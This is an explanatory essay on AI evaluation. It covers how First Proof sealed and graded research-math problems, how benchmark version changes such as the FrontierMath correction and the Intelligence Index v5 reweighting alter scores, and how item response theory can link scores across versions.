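If the answer key is wrong for 25 of the 500 bookkeeping questions, an enclave will still grade against it and a zero-knowledge proof will still confirm the resulting score. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find, because a developer whose model's right answer was marked wrong can't look at the question and object. MLCommons working groups wrote AILuminate's criteria for judging replies, but most of their members did not see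 the prompts.

Correct answers don't guarantee a useful test either. The bookkeeping questions might all concern small shops, while the customer runs a hospital. NIST warns against expecting a model's results on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data. To judge whether a test suits their purpose, customers need subject experts to read the questions, either in confidence before the test or publicly after it is retired.

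## What happened when mathematicians sealed the answers and released them later?

If test authors are willing to use each question only once, they can publish the questions and keep only the answers secret until the test is over. Eleven mathematicians tried this with a test called First Proof. On 5 February 2026 they posted ten research questions online and uploaded their own proofs in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions on any AI system until the mathematicians released the proofs on 13 February.

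One organiser, Daniel Spielman, gave a motive in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. He said almost all the papers about people using language models came from the companies that produce the models, which made the papers look like "a bit of an advertisement".

The questions came from the organisers' own unpublished research, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026). Most were lemmas, small results used to prove a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The organisers first tried roughly 20 candidates on commercial models and kept only questions for which no model found an existing answer.

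### What the seal protected

Solvers could search the web freely, and although the organisers' proofs weren't online, some of the ideas were. Question 1's author had earlier posted a short sketch of the proof on his homepage. Question 9 extended a theorem that its author had published in 2024, and the main idea of one AI solution to question 10 was in an older paper.

The seal was also meant to stop the organisers from quietly changing their proofs. Tamara Kolda, who wrote question 10, found that a model's solution needed less computation than hers. She said so openly, but without a seal she could have swapped in the better method and nobody outside the group would have known.

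This protection matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because experts can check whether a substituted proof is correct. Without the protection, an author of the bookkeeping test could change one amount in the answer key to turn a model's wrong answer into a right one.

### How an encrypted file differs from a commitment

A published hash binds its author to a text, but nobody can read the text from the hash. An encrypted file contains the whole text, which anyone with the key can read. Encryption is designed to hide a text, though, and some kinds don't bind the author to it.

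Suppose an accountant seals the answer 480 by adding a secret key, 275, one digit at a time and ignoring any carrying. The published result is 655. Subtracting 275 in the same way gives back 480. But an accountant who later prefers the answer 520 can claim that the key was 135, since 520 plus 135 also gives 655. This cipher, called a one-time pad, hides the answer perfectly, but it lets the accountant later claim that the answer was any three-digit number.

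Most modern ciphers use a short key for a text of any length. If an author honestly encrypts a five-page proof, almost every other key will turn the file into gibberish, so the author has no practical way to produce a different proof later. But a dishonest author who plans ahead can prepare a file that opens to two different readable documents under two keys. Cryptographers have built such files even with AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method. The trick relies on file formats that let a viewer skip stray data. Each key makes one document readable and turns the other into junk that the viewer ignores.

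An encrypted file therefore binds its author only if the author fixes the decryption method in advance and can't switch to a second key. The author can easily rule out a second key by publishing a SHA-256 hash of the original key next to the file. A random 256-bit key is too long to guess, so this hash needs no salt. Outsiders also need their own copies of the file, or a timestamped hash of it, in case the author replaces the file itself.

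Abouzaid and colleagues do not name the cipher or a hash in their account of the procedure. They state that the proofs they later published are identical to the ones they encrypted, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. None of them worked for or advised an AI company during the project, but a test author with money at stake should publish the extra hash.

Encryption has a practical advantage over a bare hash. Readers already hold the encrypted answers, so the author only has to release a short key, and can leave a copy with someone else who will release it if the author doesn't. But encryption is a poor choice for a test set that should stay private for years because, unlike a salted hash, it has a key that would expose everything if it leaked.

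### The first results

On 4 and 5 February, the organisers ran the questions on two public systems. The models confidently presented proofs for every problem, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. On question 1, ChatGPT found the sketch on the author's homepage and cited it as a detailed proof. On question 3, the best attempt used a general method that the question's wording ruled out.

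OpenAI and Google did much better with their own systems. The table compares the three sets of results. OpenAI's results come from its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and those for Google's research agent Aletheia come from *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

| | Organisers | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think | An unreleased model, still in training | Aletheia, built on Gemini 3 Deep Think |
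| Human help | Fixed prompts only | Staff suggested strategies to retry and asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback | None, according to Google |
| Attempts | Several runs, with comments on the best | For some problems, the best of a few | At least two on problem 7 |
| Who judged | The author of each question | OpenAI, using feedback from experts | Experts, by majority |
| Correct | 9 and 10 | Probably 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |

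Better models probably explain part of the gap between two correct answers and five or six. Extra attempts, human help and more generous judging may also have contributed, but the published results don't show how much each factor mattered.

OpenAI's result combines the work of different versions of a model, which solved problems 9 and 10 early in the week and others as its training continued. OpenAI's chief scientist first said six proofs were likely to be correct, but the company later withdrew the one for problem 2. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, including the failures, but readers can't see everything that led to them because its researchers didn't keep clear transcripts, according to The Stack. OpenAI described the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

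Google's experts disagreed about problem 8. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes two proofs that Aletheia produced for problem 7, one invalid and one valid. Whether that counts as solving the problem depends on how many attempts are allowed, and First Proof had set no limit.

The press reported that the rules forbade human mathematical help. The organisers later wrote that they had neither enforced rules about how people used the problems nor graded the answers. Participants could also leave their failures unreported. The two companies' lists together cover eight of the ten problems, but Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, gives the total for all AI systems as "at least six".

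### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on ten new problems, with human proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers didn't have to publish sealed answers this time, because the problems also stayed private until grading was over. The AI companies' servers received the problems during the test, but a leak could do little harm because the organisers planned to publish everything within days and never reuse it.

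The organisers turned down offers to test unreleased models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems available to them, and to publish the code, prompts and logs. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses that call public models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no human help.

The contributors had to register in advance how new and difficult each proof was. They also tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work, and the models solved none of the final ten in these trials. A score of six out of ten does not estimate the share of all research lemmas that AI could prove in June, because the organisers had already removed some that were easy for AI.

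The screening also disadvantaged one entrant. Princeton's harness, Momus, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems in the screening. The other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers left out of the screening because OpenAI didn't offer it with a guarantee to retain no data. Momus also had technical faults during the run.

Thirty expert referees graded 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Fixing a mathematical gap counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust another expert to do it without needing to check the correction themselves. The editors, who knew which system had written each proof, made the final decisions and published their reasoning with the referees' reports.

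| System | Problems passed | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | About $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven", because some proofs were close to the line between minor and major revisions. Another reason to consider seven is that errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything for problem 6, which only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too.

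The proofs that passed varied in originality. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed equation, ProofCouncil impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a new approach. On problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a published paper by the problem's author. ProofCouncil followed parts of that paper line by line, down to the labels, and never cited it. The referees said that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the organisers had told them not to fail a correct proof over its citations.

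Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil proved it for some new values and passed, even though it missed a connection that would have covered all the very small ones.

### The price of using a test once

Thirty referees working two days each comes to about 60 working days, or a day and a half per proof. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. Writing the problems is also slow work, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might create and solve a few suitable questions a year. The second round relied partly on donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of that money went to the referees. OpenAI also entered the round, although its donation was unrestricted and the editors took no pay.

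Ten problems is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for six passes out of ten runs from about 26% to 88%. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, on the nine problems both systems completed, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four. That is a difference of two problems, and if two equally good systems differed on two problems, one or the other would win both half the time. Estimating a 60% success rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 problems, or 37 batches of this size.

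Organisers also cannot easily make one batch as hard as the last. The mathematicians who wrote problem 6 had worked on it and a related conjecture for four or five months in total, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Those who wrote problem 8 thought an advanced graduate student could solve it, and gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 40% to 50% chance of verifying the answer properly, but no system passed.

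A third batch followed in October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The rise from six to nine doesn't necessarily show that ProofCouncil improved, because the organisers used new problems, allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages and changed the grading to a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 counting as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches for these reasons.

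The June scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do in mathematics. OpenAI's Astra had solved ten long-open problems by early August (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians regard as the central problem of number theory. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, certified that proof before a complete human-readable version existed.

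Proof checkers could make later batches much easier to grade if systems had to submit their proofs in a form the checkers accept. An expert would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question and judge whether the proof is new and credits earlier work. The organisers would still need ten new questions for each batch.

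## What changes when a benchmark gets a new version?

The First Proof organisers write new questions for every batch, so few readers expect scores from different batches to be comparable. Most benchmarks keep their name and many of their questions for years, while their authors correct mistakes, drop some questions and change the software. Suppose the accountants find that their answers to 25 of the 500 bookkeeping questions are wrong, and publish version 1.1. A model that scored 80% on version 1.0 now scores 83%. Whether either score can be compared with another model's depends on what the accountants changed and which records the evaluator kept.

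### Four kinds of change

When the accountants correct the answer key, the evaluator can mark the model's saved replies again without rerunning the model. If the model had given the right amount for 18 of the 25 questions and the accountants' wrong amount for 2, it gains 18 points and loses 2, so its total rises from 400 to 416, or 83.2%. But if the accountants reword a question, the model has to answer the new version.

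Epoch AI faced both situations in January 2026 with Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a grading error, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five models gained credit for that problem. Another problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it. Epoch did not rerun the weaker models, so their scores could be too low by up to one problem in 48, or about 2 percentage points.

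Authors also add and remove items. After a removal, an evaluator who kept the result for each item can recalculate the old scores without rerunning any models. After an addition, the evaluator has to run the older models on the new items, though all the models remain comparable on the items that both versions share. The choice of items can change scores substantially. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that it leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 72% of the others would score 84% on the full set but 72% on the hard subset.

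A change to the scoring rule usually requires only regrading existing answers. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for checking programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code failed under the old limit. A change to the harness is more expensive because models have to be rerun. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens for each FrontierMath problem, and regrading old answers could not show what a model would have done with the larger budget. Epoch reran a selection of recent, high-performing models, so the scores of many older ones still reflect the smaller budget.

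The last kind of change affects only composite indexes, which average several benchmarks. If the publisher changes the weights, anyone with the component scores can recalculate the index for every model.

| Change | What happens to old scores | How to restore the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key corrected | Wrong on the affected items | Regrade saved replies |
| Question reworded | No result for the new wording | Rerun those questions |
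| Items removed | Usable after recalculation | Use the results for each item |
| Items added | Usable on the shared items | Run older models on the new items |
| Scoring rule changed | Out of date | Regrade saved replies |
| Harness or limits changed | Usable only as results for the old set-up | Rerun the test |
| Index weights changed | Component scores still usable | Recalculate the index |

A reader who has only the published 80% score can't do any of this. Evaluators who want their scores to remain usable after a correction should therefore keep every reply and publish the result for each item, identifying private items only by code number.

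### What a version label should record

A version number is useful only if readers can look up exactly what it covers. A full label would record the six parts in this table, which is filled in for the bookkeeping test.

| Part | Example entry | Change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Item set | 500 items, with the SHA-256 hash of the file | Someone ran only 480 |
| Scoring code | Exact revision of the marking program | Amounts within 1% now count as right |
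| Harness | Name, revision, prompt, tools and token limit | The model got a second attempt |
| Environment | Operating system image, memory, time limits and network access | The agent could search the web |
| Grader model | None, or the exact model, settings and prompt | A more lenient model marked the replies |
| Date | Day of the run and day of the marking | A hosted model or grader changed in between |

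Two evaluators who download the latest tasks on different days can get different tests. To prevent this, an evaluator can name an exact revision, such as a git commit. This is called pinning. Artificial Analysis pinned Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, to commit 74221fb, the state of the dataset on 14 August 2025. Anyone with the repository can retrieve the same files.

Pinning the files does not freeze everything they rely on. Artificial Analysis still had to drop a few pinned tasks because of problems with the outside software those tasks needed. Grader models are a bigger difficulty, because a company that hosts one can withdraw it. Artificial Analysis replaced two graders for this reason in the first half of 2026. In another test, a language model plays a customer talking to the agent. Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so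 that the same model would stay available. Evaluators could also use open-weight models as graders, although the best graders may not be open.

Version numbers often don't show how much a benchmark has changed. FrontierMath moved to version 1.1.0 when Epoch increased the token budget tenfold, and to versions 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 when Epoch upgraded a software library. It would be clearer to change the first number whenever new scores can't be compared with old ones. The second number could then change when the evaluator makes a correction and rescores every listed model.

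### The FrontierMath correction of June 2026

FrontierMath's problems are so hard that mistakes in them are difficult to spot, and few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could see the private ones. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and held back new scores until people had checked the flagged problems. The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

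| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and about 73% on the new one. These figures come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took them from different reports, so the two runs may differ in some details.

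GPT-5.5 did not have to improve for its score to double. When the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. GPT-5.5's exact score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48, and no model could earn a point on them, a perfect model would have scored 29 out of 48, or 60%. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%.

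That still leaves a gap between 59% and 73%. The new Tier 4 has 41 private problems, 29 that were already sound and 12 that were corrected. If GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems and done as well as before on the rest, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. Some of the rise therefore probably came from luck or from differences between the runs. The second score has a margin of error of plus or minus 7 points. For Google's AI co-mathematician, the same calculation gives a rise from 48% to 79%, and its reported score on version 2 is 76%. The correction alone could account for that rise, although the system's first run wasn't subject to the computing limits that applied to other models.

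Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings on version 2 are similar and that all scores are higher. We would expect this if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. Suppose two models can solve 60% and 40% of sound problems, but 40% of the test is faulty and both models fail that part. They score 36% and 24%. Their order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

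The errors would have mattered much more to anyone using a fixed threshold. A customer who required 50% on Tier 4 would have rejected GPT-5.5 on the old version and accepted it on the new one. A sealed plan could not have prevented this, but it could have specified what would happen to the threshold if the test were corrected.

Physics benchmarks have this problem too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers checked the questions, reference solutions and model replies in six benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong to faulty marking, wrong reference solutions or unclear questions. After corrections, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and from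 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark.

Sous's experts excluded some questions they could not repair, so the higher scores come from a somewhat different set of questions as well as a better answer key. Checking answers marked wrong is also more likely to find mistakes that lowered a model's score than mistakes that raised it. To correct the scores fairly, reviewers have to check the answers marked right just as carefully.

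### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The FrontierMath correction was meant to keep the test's subject the same. A new version of a composite index can change what the index measures, because its publisher chooses both the tests and their weights. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The table compares the weights in version 5 with those in version 4.3, from September.

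| Test | Subject | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several office applications | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Work tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | Dropped |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | 10% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | – | 15% |
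| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | Dropped |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10%, replaced by the hard subset of version 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 10% | 10%, replaced by HLE-Diamond |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding invented answers | 15% | 15%, upgraded to version 1.1 |
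| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | Dropped |

New or revised tests make up 65% of version 5, so changing the weights is not enough to convert an old index score into a new one. The conversion also requires results on those tests, which older models may not have.

There are good reasons for the changes. Tests with private items or answers now make up 60% of the index, which lowers the risk of contamination. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and CritPt also revised its questions. Artificial Analysis removed from AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published. At launch, no model scored above 78% on any of the tests that report a percentage, so the index can still measure improvement. On the same day, the company started a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one scale.

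### Why the gap between models quadrupled

Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on version 4 of the benchmark and fell to ninth the following week, when version 5 appeared. Artificial Analysis classed Kimi as an open-weight model. It had trailed the leading proprietary model by 3 points on version 4, but on version 5 it trailed by 12, scoring 46 to the 58 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

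Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, so the size of the gap also depends on whether Kimi counts. The 12 in the second row comes from the news site The Decoder, which Pearl quotes.

| Best open-weight model | Points behind the leader on version 4.3 | Points behind on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 12 |
| Counting only models with released weights | 12 | 26 |

The gap grew by either count, but the index had begun measuring different things, so this doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse in October. Multiplying the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi on each test by that test's weight shows where the points came from. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which version 4.3 did not include, they scored 59% and 34%. With a weight of 0.15, that 25-point difference contributes almost 4 points. HLE-Diamond contributes another 3 and CritPt about 1.6, so these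 three tests account for about 8.5 of the 12 points.

Pearl presents the private tests as an attempt to curb training on benchmark questions, but the scores are only weak evidence that Kimi benefited from such training. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Kimi came first on a third, Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, developers would have had little time to train on Terminal-Bench-Science, since it is still at version 0.1. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority. That explanation fits the scores at least as well as training on benchmark questions does.

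Images may also affect some models' scores. Artificial Analysis used to run only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. A model that cannot process images receives only the text and still has to answer all 1,000. This could lower its score by up to 27 points on the test and 2.7 on the index.

So the complaint that an update reorders models overnight is accurate, and the order has commercial value. The day after version 5 appeared, Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model and cited its first place on the index in the second sentence. Pearl points out that Artificial Analysis is a private firm, not a standards body. The firm sets the weights by its own judgement, and small differences at the top depend on them. Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 at launch. Claude was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and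 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would cancel a one-point lead.

Keeping the old index would also have had drawbacks, since it relied more on public tests and on questions with known faults. Artificial Analysis published the new weights and acknowledged the wider gap in its announcement. It could have made the change easier to judge by announcing the weights before anyone had scores on the new tests, and by publishing both versions side by side for a few months. Readers could then have told the effect of a new test apart from the effect of a new model.

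### One name, several tests

Even without a new version, two scores under one benchmark name can come from different sets of problems. OpenAI's published FrontierMath scores for its o3 model may come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch lists this as one possible reason the scores differ, along with a stronger scaffold and more computing time at OpenAI. Epoch itself tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3 because the hosting service kept failing, and disclosed this in a note.

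Two versions of a benchmark can use identical items and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark, and Artificial Analysis both use the same 100 tasks. Surge sends each model the original PDF and has Gemini 3.5 Flash mark the answers. Artificial Analysis sends extracted text, with page images for models that accept them, and has GPT-5.6 Luna mark the answers. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis adds "AA" to the names of its own versions of some other tests, such as AutomationBench-AA, but it publishes its GDP.pdf results under the original name.

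Some changes don't appear in a benchmark's version label, even when the publisher discloses them elsewhere. Artificial Analysis replaced the grader models for AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA and reset the GDPval-AA ratings while its Intelligence Index stayed at version 4.0, which ran from January to June 2026. The version history lists these changes without dates, so a reader who saved a score marked "4.0" can't tell which grader produced it. In November the company regraded every model on CritPt v2 and moved to version 5.0.1, but the heading of its methodology page still gave the version as 5.0.

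Version labels also omit the date on which Artificial Analysis fixed part of a score. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing their work in pairs, and a model's rating can shift as others join. For the index, the company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model. Two models on the same version of the index can therefore have ratings frozen in different months.

Faults during a run can be just as hard to see. When Epoch first tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of errors in the model's online service. Epoch marked them wrong, and the model scored 10%. If it had solved all 21, it would have scored about 17%. A later rerun had no such errors, but anyone who had copied the first score would not know that.

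### When organisations disagree about a score

Reuel and colleagues measured how often published results for the same benchmark disagree. Their *Evaluation Cards* collection has 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported on the same model, benchmark and measure. Scores diverged by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). The share was only 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, a wider set that they counted differently. Both figures cover a small and probably unusual part of the record, since nearly all pairs have a score from only one party.

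Different versions must explain some of the disagreement, but nobody can calculate how much from these records. The collection has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, withdrawn or replaced by a newer version, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues trace each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single measure. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH" to the advanced questions in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, as run by Artificial Analysis. These levels separate many results that share a name, but none is reserved for the version.

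Organisations can also get different scores on the same version if they use different prompts, reply limits or reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, scores 35 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. Scores also vary by chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for. On the 41 private problems in the new FrontierMath Tier 4, two runs of the same model that differ by three correct answers are 7 points apart.

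Readers usually lack the information to tell these causes apart. The collection has results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Two organisations with different results could largely determine the cause by exchanging full version labels, model settings and the result for each item. If the labels and settings match, they can rerun the items whose results differ and see whether the disagreement persists.

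## How can scores from different versions be compared?

Suppose the accountants replace 400 of their 500 bookkeeping questions and publish version 2.0. An older model scored 80% on version 1.0, and a newer one scores 76% on version 2.0. The newer model could be worse, or the new questions could be harder. The surest way to find out is to run both models on the same version.

### Running the old models again

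Rerunning the older model on the new version gives comparable scores whatever changed between versions, provided the evaluator uses the same harness and settings for both models. This is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the older model. Open-weight models stay available, so a few of them make good permanent reference points. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis fixes the scale of GDPval-AA v2.1 by setting the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1600. But it ties AA-Briefcase to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could withdraw.

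Reruns can also be expensive. Among the ten top-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared in October, the average cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. At those prices, running 500 tasks once would cost $480 to $6,520 per model.

An old model may also be unable to use the new version's interface. Artificial Analysis now runs CritPt, the physics test, with a tool for executing code. A model never trained to use tools could fail the test even if it can do the physics, so rerunning it would not show whether the questions had become harder.

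### Rescoring saved replies

If a new version changes only the scoring, the evaluator can rescore the old model's saved replies. AA-Briefcase v1.1, for example, differs from v1 only in the statistical method that turns comparisons into ratings. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

Rescoring old answers is not enough if the new rule would have changed how the model answered. Suppose version 1.1 deducts a point for every wrong amount. A model told about the deduction might have left its doubtful answers blank, so deducting points from its old answers would underrate it.

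When a language model grades the replies, the evaluator should use the same grader for old and new ones. Artificial Analysis uses three graders for the pass-or-fail checks in AA-Briefcase, but always assigns a given check to the same grader.

### Linking through shared items

Neither method works for version 2.0 if the older model is no longer available, because that model never answered the 400 new questions. The evaluator could compare the two models on the 100 questions that both versions share, but a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 on 500. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, also uses the other questions.

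The simplest form of the theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*. The chance that the model answers the item correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a record of which models got which items right.

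The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every value would leave them unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point for each analysis. Suppose the evaluator analyses the two versions separately, each time setting zero at the average ability of the models tested. The shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one.

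The shared questions are identical, so they look easier only because the models that took version 2.0 are better on average, by 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. Adding 0.7 to every ability and difficulty from the new analysis puts them on the old scale. The table shows the result for an item with a difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale.

| Model | Ability in its own analysis | Ability on the old scale | Chance of success on the item |
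|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, tested on version 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Newer model, tested on version 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Average model tested on version 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 55% |

Without the adjustment, the newer model would look weaker than the older one, with a 57% chance of answering this item correctly. The adjustment also lets the evaluator estimate what the newer model would have scored on version 1.0, by averaging its chances over all 500 old questions.

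Adding a fixed number of percentage points to scores from one version would not make them comparable with scores from another. If every item in a test has the same difficulty and a new version raises it by 0.7 units, a model that scored 50% falls to 33%, but one that scored 95% falls only to 90%.

The 0.7 is an estimate. Individual shared items will shift by different amounts, partly by chance. If those shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the link has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 shared items and 0.16 with ten. With ten, the 95% interval for the newer model's chance on the item would run from about 67% to 79%, even if the rest of the analysis were exact. This error shifts the scores of all the newer models together, so it can't change their order, but it affects every comparison between an old model and a new one. It also builds up over successive versions, and after four links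 of ten items each, the standard error would be about 0.32.

This formula assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Many analyses instead give each item a slope as well as a difficulty. The two scales can then differ in unit size as well as zero point, so the evaluator also has to estimate a multiplier.

### What can break the link

If the shared questions have been on the web for a year, newer models may have trained on the answers. Suppose 25 of the 100 questions have leaked, and each is 2 units easier for the newer models than it should be. The average difficulty on the new scale then drops from −0.5 to −1.0, so the evaluator adds 1.2 instead of 0.7 and every newer model gets half a unit too much. The newer model's chance in the table rises from 73% to 82%.

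The evaluator can look for leaked items by calculating the shift for each shared item. Most would shift by about 0.7 and the leaked ones by about 2.7, so the evaluator could leave those out and recalculate. But if most of the shared items had leaked, the sound ones would look like the outliers. Authors who plan to link versions should therefore keep the shared items private from the start.

The two versions may also test different skills. Suppose version 2.0 adds scanned invoices, while all the shared questions are plain text. A model that knows bookkeeping but reads images badly would fall behind other models on version 2.0, so no single adjustment would be right for every model. The evaluator can check for this by estimating each model's ability separately from the shared questions and the new ones. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a research tool that examines benchmarks question by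 question to find which capabilities they measure.

Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability. On a test of 500 equally difficult items, going from 250 to 251 correct answers raises the estimated ability by 0.008, while going from 498 to 499 raises it by 0.7, as much as the adjustment between versions. A model that gets all 500 right has no finite estimate, because under this formula a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely.

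### Item difficulty in NIST AI 800-3

Linking through shared items requires an estimate of each item's difficulty. NIST showed one way to estimate this in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report. It tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods that includes versions of the formula above. These methods typically treat the items as a random sample from a larger population whose difficulties follow a bell curve.

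If the assumptions hold, the method gives narrower confidence intervals for a model's accuracy on similar questions than simple averages do. If they don't, the intervals may be too narrow, though NIST's announcement, *New Report*, says the method offers some ways to check the assumptions. The report is about measuring accuracy on a benchmark, not linking versions, so anyone who used its difficulty estimates to link versions would have to calculate the link's error separately.

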